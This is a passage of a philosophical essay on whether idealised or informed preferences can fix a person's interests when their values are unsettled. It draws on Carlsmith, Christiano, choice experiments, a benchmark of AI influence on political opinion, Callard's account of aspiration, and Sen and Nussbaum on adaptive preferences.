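The procedure could instead be the one the person actually trusts. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for a powerful AI, largely takes this approach. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to follow people's own wishes about how to extrapolate. But the conditions about knowledge and speed apply whether or not anyone wishes for them, so part of the procedure is chosen independently of people's attitudes.

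Carlsmith has several objections to relying on people's actual attitudes to choose a method of reflection. People may be as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to want. It is also unclear why their views about procedure should overrule their other attitudes. Someone may want a colleague to suffer and also wish not to want this, but both are just desires. Above all, this approach leaves no room for mistakes about procedure, which people normally allow for. If a method of reflection would make the client give up something she cherishes, she may reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

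The steward could get a stable answer by using the procedure the client trusted in January. But this is another form of anchoring, and a mistake she made then about how to reflect would still bind her in December.

The remaining possibility is to use the procedure the person would choose if idealised, which would let us correct such mistakes. But we need a way of idealising her before we can work out what her idealised self would choose. We could require only that a procedure lead her to approve of it, but Carlsmith thinks this is far too easy to satisfy. The egoist approves of having read the novel, and a brainwasher could make someone regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. A year of company and a year of lessons would both pass if we treated them as procedures.

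Adding more checks to the reflection doesn't produce a natural stopping point. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with further copies checking every step, but he could always ask for a hundred copies or a billion years. He concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, since no hypothetical self can settle their values for them.

### Convergence, vagueness and small steps

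Carlsmith allows that all these procedures might produce much the same result. Perhaps the altruist who reads the novel first and the one who reads it last would agree after enough further reading. If so, it would hardly matter who chose the procedure. But we can only hope that human minds work this way, since nothing in the idea of reflection guarantees it.

Alternatively, we could tolerate some vagueness. Some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot but still nearly all reject a life devoted to eating bricks. That agreement would be enough to show that such a life would be a mistake for him.

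This is a good reply when the options are far apart. It doesn't help the steward choose between company and the cello, a choice on which the client's possible selves are likely to differ. It may not even rule out sorting buttons. The client would reject that life after most kinds of reflection, but not after a year of training designed to make her love it. To exclude the training from the acceptable paths of reflection, the steward needs a reason other than that it leads her to prefer sorting buttons.

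In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested moving towards an ideal self in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. The client would only have to decide whether to trust a slightly better-placed version of herself, perhaps one with more time and fewer worries, to choose the next improvement. She wouldn't have to describe her ideal self in January. The altruist could refuse to read the novel under this rule, because becoming an egoist is a large step that she doesn't approve of.

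The rule protects people from sudden changes much better than from gradual ones. Suppose the client would refuse a year of company in January but would agree to one evening a week with friends. By March she might approve of two evenings a week, and by summer she might approve of four. Lessons could lead her to the cello in the same way, and she would approve of every step along either path. A series of mildly egoistic novels might likewise convert the altruist to egoism. Christiano didn't claim to have solved this problem. He thought the rule would lose much of its value once people had fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. He also thought that even simple steps involve value judgements, because an early step can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

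### What people do when they reconsider

Experiments can test whether people change their choices to fit principles they accept. Most of these experiments use gambles, because the principles are precise and it is easy to produce conflicts between them and people's choices.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates. They first decided which of several principles could be used to make choices for them. One was transitivity, the rule about A, B and C above. Another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A when only A and B are available. Participants accepted the standard principles about 85 per cent of the time and deliberately perverse versions of them only about 10 per cent of the time. They then made 33 choices between gambles, and Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them where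 they had broken a principle they had accepted.

There were 468 such conflicts. Participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 47 per cent of them, gave up the principle in 13 per cent and made some other change in 3 per cent. They left the other 37 per cent unresolved, even though they had been explicitly invited to resolve them. When participants did make a change, they usually kept the principle and revised their choices.

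Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each principle separately and found that the result was less general. Participants revised their choices significantly more often to fit the standard principle than its perverse version only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted the principle and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the perverse version. In the original laboratory data, the corresponding figures were about 71 and 17 per cent. The effect was therefore in the same direction online but much smaller.

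An older experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974) concerned Leonard Savage's principle that if two gambles have the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to which gamble a person prefers. They gave 29 people an argument against their first choice and let them choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. In a later repetition, 147 people chose for real money. Of the 60 who had first broken the principle, 32 switched after reading a defence of it, and 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched after reading an argument against it. The number breaking the principle went from 60 to 61, so the arguments changed many people's choices without moving the group towards one answer.

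*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes how Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced the principles in the abstract and asked people to endorse them before showing them their conflicting choices. Slovic and Tversky started with the choices. This difference in order may explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in their gambles and incentives. The results may also disagree less than they first appeared to, because according to Bayle and colleagues, Nielsen and Rehbeck's own data don't show that people regard breaking the independence principle, a close relative of Savage's, as a mistake.

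People became much more consistent in a study that gave them more time to reconsider. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. The researchers showed them pairs of choices and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. Among the 237 students who repeated the procedure two to four weeks later, violations of transitivity fell from 38.1 per cent of possible cases to 5.3 per cent, and other inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent. The students revised 46 per cent of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9 per cent of those that were already consistent, so they weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked. There was no decline in violations of one principle, which concerns outcomes that might have happened but didn't.

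These results support the claim that reflection can remove conflicts within one person's preferences, but they provide much less evidence about whether different people, or different possible versions of one person, would come to agree. A cautious investor and a bold one can both have transitive preferences, and Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in the average level of caution. Similarly, the client's two later selves could each remove every inconsistency and still rank the two lives differently.

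### Using organised deliberation as a benchmark

Some researchers use the results of a real deliberative process as a benchmark instead of describing an ideal end point. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this to assess how AI models influence political opinions. Its benchmark is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey them again.

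Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four American polls covering 65 proposals, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models, either about one of these subjects or, in the control group, about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said their views had changed. Average opinion on a proposal tended to move in the direction it had moved in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so chatting with an AI model doesn't explain the pattern on its own.

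But the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how spread out they are, fell by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The rise wasn't significantly larger than any change in the control group, so the policy discussions may not have caused it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have generated what people wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

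The polls therefore give some support to the hope that opinions will converge, but the spread fell only slightly and most of the disagreement remained. The comparison also shows that two processes can move average opinion in the same direction but differ in how much they narrow the differences between individuals.

Hewitt and colleagues don't treat a perfect match with the polls as ideal, because an AI model might give someone better information than a poll did and move them the other way. They add in a shorter account, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, that a model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments. They also have to assume that another random sample of citizens would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. This is also an assumption about path dependence, because another sample would have had different discussions.

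The AI model under assessment played no part in the benchmark's polls and can't change their results, and the steward needs a standard that is independent in the same way. A steward could ask a random group of people to discuss how someone like the client should spend her evenings, and then follow the majority. The answer would be the same whichever year the client went on to have. But the organisers would have to choose the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this with complete neutrality. The majority's answer would also reflect other people's values, and the client might have good reason to ignore it.

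## The objection that a settled self is presupposed

A steward who would rather not follow strangers' values can go back to the client's own. But the standards that start from her attitudes have all used definite ratings, such as the 6 and 5 she gave the cello and company in January, and many people couldn't give ratings like these. Suppose the client wants to be good at something difficult and wants to be close to her friends, but has no view about which matters more. If she already knows everything about both lives, giving her more facts won't help.

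Critics in philosophy and economics have argued that idealised preferences can fix a person's interests only if that person already has a settled self. A settled self is a set of values that is in place before the service begins and complete enough to determine what the person would want.

### The argument in four steps

No single critic states the whole argument, but their points fit together like this:

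1. An idealised standard tied to a person's own attitudes is unaffected by a service only if its starting point is fixed independently of that service.
2. The starting point must contain enough to determine what the person would want.
3. Real people are often conflicted or undecided about exactly the matters on which the service would change them.
4. So whoever idealises or serves such people has to fill the gap, and the resulting standard partly reflects how they fill it.

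The first premise has exceptions. If enough reflection led every possible client to the same ranking, her starting ranking wouldn't matter. Bykvist's comparison doesn't need a starting ranking either, because it scores each life by the attitudes the client would have while living it. But it does need a definite fact about how she would respond to each service. An undecided client might come to rate company anywhere from 7 to 10, depending on which friends the steward introduced. If lessons would bring her to 8, the steward's choice of friends would determine which life scored higher.

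The last step also doesn't follow. An undecided client leaves a gap in the ranking, but that doesn't mean somebody else has to fill it. She might fill it herself, or the steward might manage with an incomplete ranking.

### Deciding what kind of person to be

Connie Rosati published an influential attack on full-information accounts in 1995. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), Rosati argued that these accounts identify a person with her current motivational system, and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. An adviser built from the undecided client's present motives can tell her what someone with those motives would want, but she is wondering whether to remain that sort of person.

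Norlin's (1995) review *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which shares its title with Rosati's article, sets out Rosati's reasoning in more detail. Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that her informed self may care about other things. For example, if someone freely points out her friends' faults, the informed self who advises her must empathise with them to grasp how much this hurts them. If she lacks empathy, her adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

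This argument assumes that nothing can be good for a person unless she can care about it. Sarch (2010) examined five arguments Rosati gave for views of this kind and concluded that none succeeds. If he is right, the tactless person might benefit from kindness even though she can't care about it, and Rosati's argument loses its main support.

Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser could prefer anything. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice leaves a person's tastes as they were. But someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them is also deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a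 preference. If so, idealising can make premise 2 harder to satisfy, because it removes the character a preference would come from.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to accounts that require knowing everything about the options. An account that required only what the person herself can know might be acceptable to Rosati. This restriction is sensible and would keep the client's adviser recognisably like her, but it doesn't help the undecided client, because she already knows all the facts and still has no preference.

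Beaulieu answers the charge about present motivations by counting personal ideals among those motivations. A client who spends most evenings on the sofa may still have the ideal of becoming a disciplined musician. Her adviser can take that ideal into account even though it conflicts with most of what motivates her on a given evening. This seems right, and it shows that a standard based on present motivations needn't favour staying the same.

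But the undecided client has two ideals, to be a disciplined musician and to be a friend who always has time for people. Listing both among her motivations does not resolve the conflict between them. Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed would change a person's motivations for the better. To rely on this, we need a way to tell which changes are improvements. If we ask the informed self, she may approve of whatever made her who she is, and if we use some other standard, the client's attitudes no longer settle what is in her interests.

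### The inner rational agent

Behavioural economists face a practical version of the problem, because they want to respect people's preferences but have found that those preferences depend on irrelevant details. In one experiment, students who had just received a free coffee mug asked a median price of $7.12 to sell it back. Other students, who chose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that one owns a mug is a poor reason to value it at twice as much, but this doesn't show which figure was the mistake.

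Economists often respond to such findings by treating the inconsistency as an error and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without it, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In this account, the inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and the economist's task is to identify them. They object that nobody has given a psychological account of how this agent reasons, or any evidence that its preferences exist.

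They illustrate the point with Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If Joe's values contained a formula for weighing health against pleasure, SuperReasoner could apply it, but perfect reasoning won't produce one if they don't. SuperReasoner may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and taking it would not be an error of reasoning.

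Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. Everyone can rank the tariffs by price, but there is no similar measure for ranking the cello against company.

Defenders of purification could give up the inner agent and say that purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks this is the more plausible reading, and she grants for the sake of argument that rational people must have complete and consistent preferences. Her example is a choice between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near nature. Someone who keeps switching between them may lose money, for instance to an estate agent who charges a fee each time. This is a reason to settle on one flat, but not a reason to choose the small one over the large one. Thoma's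 "precision fallacy" is the inference that because people ought to have precise preferences, we can measure their welfare precisely.

Being undecided is also different from being indifferent. If the client were exactly indifferent between lessons and company, a slightly better cello teacher would make her prefer lessons. An undecided client might hear about the better teacher and still have no preference. The steward therefore can't represent her by giving both lives the same rating.

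Thoma suspects that analysts fill such gaps with their own values. Advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier of two foods, even when a person's attitudes would fit either choice. Some formal methods for correcting choices between gambles treat people as neutral about risk, although resolving their inconsistencies in favour of caution might suit them just as well. These examples support the fourth step of the argument, but they show only what some analysts have done. Thoma herself says economists can instead report an incomplete ranking.

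### Which self is the real one?

In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) accepts the charge against Thaler and Sunstein, which he had earlier disputed. His example is a friend, Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. Mary thinks her real self is the one who keeps to her diet. Hausman allows that she could be wrong. She might really be a vacillating person who often indulges and feels guilty, or a repressed epicure still inhibited by a strict upbringing.

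Hausman proposes that we stop looking for Mary's true preferences. In his view, two helpings of mousse were a mistake because eating like that is generally bad for people in her condition. He thinks such rules are enough to justify weak interventions, such as displaying the fruit more prominently, because anyone who wants the mousse can still have it. Hausman is open about where the proposal's values come from, and it works well for Mary's case. It helps the steward much less, because no comparable rule favours music over friendship.

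Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour that the observers consider morally good. In one case, a Christian man believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. The general tendency held whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling, so observers weren't simply assuming that feelings are more genuine. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found that participants in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also tended to see the true self as good, as did people with a low opinion of humanity.

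These findings suggest that a steward who values art may sincerely believe that the client is a musician deep down, while a more sociable steward may be just as sure that she needs people. But the experiments tested strangers who had read short descriptions, and someone who has known the client for years has much more evidence. They also measured what people believe about true selves, so they can't show that nobody has one. They do give the steward good reason to distrust any certainty about the client's real self that matches the steward's own tastes.

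### People who are not yet made

Carlsmith explains in *On the limits of idealized values* why idealising would be easier for some machines than for people. He imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot in its design. We could make Clippy far better informed and more intelligent without changing what is in the slot, and check that the improved robot still wanted paperclips. But we could learn what Clippy values without the improved robot, by reading the slot.

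He assumes that people have no such slot. Their beliefs, wants and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealising is supposed to turn them into something that can play the role of Clippy's goal. If a person's values are whatever this process produces, we can't check whether it has left them unchanged. This is a problem for idealised accounts in general, because they are easiest to apply to someone whose values are already settled, and that person needs little from them beyond better information about how to get what she values.

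Carlsmith also describes how a person could become ideal and still fail to reach a decision. Suppose the client believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, this means she should do whatever she would do, but that is what she is trying to work out. She can decide only by making a choice that doesn't try to match some further version of herself.

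Carlsmith's view that people partly create their values by choosing rests partly on the idea that they are "not yet fully made". Idealisers hope that a person's ideal self is already determined, as a tree is by its seed, so that we only need to work out how the person will grow. Carlsmith doubts that people are generally like this. He thinks they can reject an ideal self even when every procedure leads to it. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to disown that self.

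Someone may object that a choice guided by no prior standard is no better than tossing a coin. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out reply, but he points out that such choices don't leave people indifferent, whereas a coin toss between identical options would. The undecided client might choose the cello and commit herself to it for life. That seems different from picking one of two identical tins of soup, even if nothing beforehand made the cello the right choice.

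If her choice helps to create her good, she can fill the gap herself, and the fourth step of the argument fails in her case. But what happens just before she chooses also matters a great deal. A steward who takes her to a superb concert the evening before may influence what becomes good for her, without telling her anything false or giving her new information. Carlsmith's view gives the steward a reason to leave the choice to her, but not a way to avoid influencing it.

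### What a person's dispositions might settle

Perhaps the client is more settled than she realises. People have many dispositions they never put into words, and her undecided answer in January may be a poor guide to them. She might look forward to practice and dread parties, or envy her musical friends much more than her popular ones. Thoma likewise holds that preferences ideally track a wider set of desires and commitments. If the steward looks carefully at how the client lives, the apparent gap may close.

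When a client says "I don't know", her dispositions sometimes supply an answer, and an adviser who looked no further would miss a good deal that she could recognise as her own. But more dispositions don't necessarily make a person more consistent. Suppose she practises the cello on 80 per cent of wet evenings and goes out on 80 per cent of dry ones. She would look like a cellist in a wet December and a socialite in a dry one. Watching her for ten years would show very accurately how often she does each, but those frequencies would still depend on the climate.

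Carlsmith makes a similar point about how people choose a method of reflection. There may be a fact about what Bob would do in any fully described situation, but it might depend on the weather or his breakfast. It takes a lot of interpretation to treat all these responses as attempts to carry out one hidden plan, with the awkward ones counted as mistakes. The interpreter has to decide which of the client's evenings are typical of her, which is another way of filling the gap.

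### Working towards values one does not yet have

The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who are unsettled in a different way. An aspirant is trying to acquire a value she can't yet fully grasp. Someone might take a classical music class because she suspects there is something in the music worth loving, although most of it still bores her. Her present tastes don't justify the effort, and she can't yet feel the love that would justify it.

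Callard calls the client's reasons "proleptic". Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, explains that such a reason has one side that appeals to the person as she is now and another that she will fully see only once she has changed. The client might start lessons partly because she admires her teacher and partly because she senses that the teacher hears something she doesn't. Her admiration gets her to the lesson, but she also hopes to learn to hear what the teacher hears.

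Aspirants need teachers and encouragement, but Callard insists that a mentor can't implant a love of music and that learners must do part of the work themselves. On this account, a steward can help an unsettled client without settling everything for her. The account also describes learning to love an art better than either anchored standard does, because the learner's earlier self didn't yet understand the art's value and the self who never had lessons may never understand it.

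Not every change is like this. The client may come to love company because the steward keeps inviting people round, without trying to value it more. An aspirant can also be wrong about whether there is anything to grasp. A charismatic steward might persuade her that sorting buttons has hidden depths, and she might work for months to appreciate them. If it has none, her effort is wasted, but we can't tell this from her attitudes alone.

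Lang uses another of Callard's distinctions to examine conflicts between values. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a mountain walk and an orchestra, but she can easily value both. In other cases, taking one value seriously makes the other look worthless, so a person seems to need two points of view at once to appreciate both. Callard thinks deliberation can often settle the first kind of conflict but not the second. The steward should find out which kind the client faces. If she only lacks enough evenings for both cello practice and company, a mixture may suit her well. If devotion to the cello makes every party seem a waste of time, a mixture might leave her dissatisfied with both.

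Lang's subject is a personalised AI adviser that helps people live by their own standards. It would model both the user as they are and the person they aspire to be, and give advice aimed at narrowing the gap between the two. When the user's aspirations seem to change, the adviser must either "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever the user says now.

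In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to return to vegetarianism asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser recommends against it, and the user replies that they don't recognise themselves in its picture of who they want to be. The adviser's model may have been wrong all along, or the user may have changed their mind, or they may want the meat and be making excuses. An adviser that always kept to its earlier picture of the user would ignore real changes of mind, but one that always followed the user's latest wishes would indulge every temptation.

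Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask what the user felt on hearing its advice and whether they had met similar demands before. It would expect a fuller explanation of a sudden, drastic change than of a small one, and if the answers were inconclusive, it would leave its models unchanged for now. The user would still make the decision. Lang presumes in favour of the values a user has endorsed after deliberation, but does not treat them as decisive. He mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape while believing this is wrong, and whose sympathy is a better guide than his principles.

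This is good advice for telling a lapse from a change of mind. But it is biased against people who have changed deeply and can't explain why, because the adviser is less likely to accept the change. And when the person is undecided, the conversation may help to produce the aspiration it was meant to detect, which Lang calls the interference problem. A user who trusts the adviser may accept a false claim about themselves, and the claim can then become true. Lang suggests cautious forms of influence by default and points out that friends, families and advertisers already affect people's values. That is true, but it means accepting that talking things through won't always reveal a preference that was already there.

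### Ranking only what the person's values settle

An undecided client may still be quite clear about many other things. Thoma recommends frameworks that rank options where a person's preferences agree and leave the rest unranked. The steward could list the plausible ways in which the client might settle her conflict, and count one option as better than another only if it scores higher in all of them. In January, the list might look like this:

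| If the client decided that | Cello | Company | Empty year | Sorting buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Friendship matters more | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Both matter equally | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The table settles five of the six pairs of options. The cello and company both beat an empty year, and all three beat sorting buttons, which leaves only the choice between the cello and company open. The steward can therefore rule out the button training without deciding anything on the client's behalf, so the fourth step of the argument is too strong. An unsettled self may provide enough grounds to reject a bad service without providing enough to choose between good ones.

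The steward still has to choose between the lessons and the company, but can admit that the client's values allow either rather than pretend to have discovered a hidden preference. Thoma notes that incomplete rankings can still guide policy where people's interests are clear, as with some pension defaults. Such rankings also count against interfering with people who are only changing their minds between acceptable options.

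The method has two weaknesses. First, somebody must decide which rows are plausible. If the steward added a row for the woman who has learned to adore buttons, sorting buttons would no longer be worse than the rest. Second, every plausible row might favour buttons after a year of button training, so the steward has to use the January rows. This is a form of anchoring, although it requires much less of her earlier self than a complete ranking would.

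A series of acceptable choices can also leave the client worse off. Suppose an excellent teacher would raise the cello's score by half a point in every row. The steward moves her from lessons with this teacher to company, which doesn't count as a loss on the table because company scores higher in the row that favours friendship. The steward then moves her from company to lessons with an ordinary teacher, which doesn't count as a loss either. But she now has a worse teacher than she started with, and her plan scores half a point lower in every row. To avoid this, the steward must compare each new plan with every option the client has already given up, as well as with what she has now.

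### Wronging someone who has not decided

The steward can also wrong the client without acting against any preference between the cello and company. If the steward hides her friends' invitations so that she will practise, the steward can't defend this by pointing out that she hadn't yet decided which life she preferred. She may have wanted to decide for herself, and the steward has prevented that. A person can have an interest in making a choice herself even before she knows which option she prefers.

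We have to be careful not to presuppose a settled self when we explain this wrong. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman and Welch (2010) object to some nudges because they exploit flaws in people's thinking instead of persuading them rationally, and so reduce their control over their own evaluations. Infante and colleagues suspect that this objection brings back the inner rational agent, whose judgements would be entirely its own if nobody interfered. But there is a simpler explanation of why it was wrong to hide the invitations. The client lost chances to see her friends and to learn from how those evenings went, and the steward lied to her about it. She can be wronged in these ways without having a finished set of values.

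This reply protects people who are still unsettled from deceitful and domineering stewards, but it doesn't tell an honest steward which evenings to arrange. It is also weaker if the client doesn't much want to decide for herself. Some people would gladly let a trusted friend plan their year, and a steward who insisted that they work out their own ideals would be imposing an ideal too.

### Valuing opportunity instead

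Sugden would avoid the need for a settled self by measuring opportunity. The "opportunity criterion" he proposed in 2004 values people's opportunities to get whatever they might turn out to want, whether or not their choices reveal a consistent preference. A client who may choose between practice and company each evening has more opportunity than one who may only practise, because she has an extra option, even if she chooses differently when it rains.

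Infante and colleagues recommend the criterion as one way for economics to do without purified preferences. They admit that it may seem unappealing to someone who imagines advising a benevolent planner, but suggest thinking of citizens as employers and public officials as their agents. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices. The steward would therefore keep a teacher and a sociable group of friends available and let the client decide as the year goes on. This arrangement is hard to improve on for an undecided client who enjoys choosing.

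The criterion is less useful when the steward can't offer both lessons and company. A year with only lessons and a year with only company each contain something the other lacks, so comparing them doesn't show which gives the client more opportunity. A free choice every evening can also close off opportunities that take longer to develop. If she practises only when she feels like it, she may never play well enough to join an orchestra. Some people want fewer options for this reason, like Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food.

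The opportunity criterion also measures only how wide a choice the steward gives the client, not whether her life goes better for what she chooses. Suppose the steward leaves the teacher and the friends available but spends the year encouraging her to love sorting buttons. By December she sorts buttons every evening and ignores the cello. All her original options are still open, so a steward who judged the year only by her options would find nothing wrong with it.

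## Children and people who have adapted to hardship

Some upbringings are plainly bad for the child. We can't judge them by what the child preferred beforehand, because a newborn has no ideals, unlike the undecided client, who has two to choose between. We also can't judge them by what the child would have wanted without any upbringing, because no child survives without one.

Suppose one couple brings up a daughter to love music. Another brings up a daughter to believe that she matters less than her brothers, and to want only to wait on them. Both daughters grow up content, know how their parents raised them and approve of it. If their preferences determined how good each upbringing was, the second would be as good as the first.

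### What a good upbringing aims at

A decade after her attack on full-information accounts, Rosati (2006), in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good*, examined how parents shape what their children want. She starts from the practical problem that everyone has one life, limited money and more desires than they can satisfy. People therefore need a coherent, stable and attractive ordering of their aims, and parents influence that ordering long before a child can work on it.

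Rosati thinks good parents try to raise a happy, autonomous adult, and by "happy" she means flourishing, not just pleased. She gives a central place to a sense of one's own worth, which, unlike self-esteem, doesn't depend on merits such as playing the cello well. She thinks people without it would see no reason to do anything for their own sake. The daughter who waits on her brothers lacks it, so her upbringing has failed her even though she can satisfy every preference it gave her.

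The aim of raising an autonomous person also limits how parents may shape a child's preferences. Rosati says that effective parents respect norms such as consistency and responsiveness to information, because ignoring them would defeat that aim. A father who got his son to love music by lying to him about football would be working against it.

This standard stays the same whatever the upbringing, but it doesn't come from the child's preferences. Rosati denies that a person's good consists merely in satisfying well-formed and well-ordered preferences, and she accepts that her claims about worth depend on persons really having value. Her account provides convincing grounds for condemning the servile upbringing. It offers much less help in choosing between a musical home and a sporting one, because either could produce a confident, autonomous adult.

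A child's temperament might help with that choice. If a child can't sit still at a piano, the parents have a good reason to try football. But *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* argues that innate tendencies can't show which of a person's desires are their own. It proposes that a desire belongs to someone who can exercise first-person authority over it, roughly meaning that they can settle for themselves whether to hold it. People can have this authority over desires that others taught them, so having it doesn't reveal a hidden self that the parents should have consulted.

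Parents even influence the standard by which their grown child will judge them. Schroeder (2020) argues that parents have the power to "cause and constitute" which actions fit a person's self, and so which actions turn out to have been autonomous. Suppose a mother makes her reluctant son practise music, and he grows up to care deeply about it. The practice then fits the self he came to have. Schroeder concludes that a committed, forward-looking relationship leaves room for paternalism that doesn't interfere with autonomy, although there may be other objections to such paternalism. The servile daughter's parents had this power too, so the fit between her self and her life doesn't excuse what they did.

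Richard Arneson's *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006) asks which desires people should form if their lives are to go well. Arneson holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and he judges desires largely by whether having them leads to a life rich in such goods. A difficult ambition may then be worth instilling in a child, even if the child would have been easier to satisfy without it. If satisfying desires were all that mattered, parents should instead give their children modest desires that are easy to meet. Arneson's view gives parents guidance that preferences can't, but they need to know which things are good for people, and they may be wrong about that.

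### The fox and the grapes

Adults can also have adaptive preferences, which are preferences shaped by the options a person has or lacks. Jon Elster introduced the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. If only satisfied preferences count, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster thought this was a serious fault in utilitarianism, since the fox dislikes the grapes only because he can't have them.

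Elster distinguished this kind of adjustment, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberate "character planning". Suppose the client injures her hand and can no longer play the cello. She might gradually come to feel that the cello was always a dull instrument. Or she might decide to take up singing and work at loving it. Elster observed that people who adjust without noticing tend to think less of what they can't have, whereas people who plan tend to think more highly of what they can.

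He also distinguished adaptation from learning. If the client lost interest in the cello because she had learned something about it, she should still feel that way after her hand recovers. If she was only adapting, her old love of it may well return once she can play again.

How a preference arose is still a poor guide to whether it is good for the person who has it. A man of seventy may stop wanting to run marathons without deciding to, and he is probably better off than if he still longed to. Conversely, someone might carefully plan her character and talk herself into accepting a job that is ruining her health. Elster's distinction, like Christman's condition on how a want developed, is more useful for judging whether a preference is a person's own.

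### People who are content with little

Amartya Sen thought that adaptation made contentment a bad measure of how well poor people are doing. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen thought they rated their health better because they had learned to expect little, not because they were so much healthier than the men.

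Martha Nussbaum described similar cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than men received, with no prospect of promotion, and accepted this as the way things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and regarded the beatings as painful but part of a woman's lot. In a desert area near Mahabubnagar, women who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water did not consider their conditions unhealthy until discussions began under a government programme. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor.

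A defender of idealised preferences could say that these women lacked information, and that their informed preferences would have been different all along. This is persuasive for the women near Mahabubnagar, who learned that other people lived differently and that their own conditions were making them ill, and soon wanted something better. It may also explain some of the widows' answers, since a doctor could have corrected a mistaken belief about their health.

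The reply works less well for Jayamma, who already knew that the men earned more. She mainly needed the thought that she was entitled to the same wages. Likewise, a widow might learn that she was anaemic and still think that a widow's health didn't matter much. Full information removes adaptation where hardship has changed people's beliefs about the facts, but their informed selves may be just as resigned if it has changed what they think they deserve.

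Nussbaum therefore relies on a list of central capabilities that every person should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. She uses the list to support a claim on governments, not as a full theory of what makes a life go well. But with it she can criticise Jayamma's situation without first showing that Jayamma would object to it.

### Making the best of bad options

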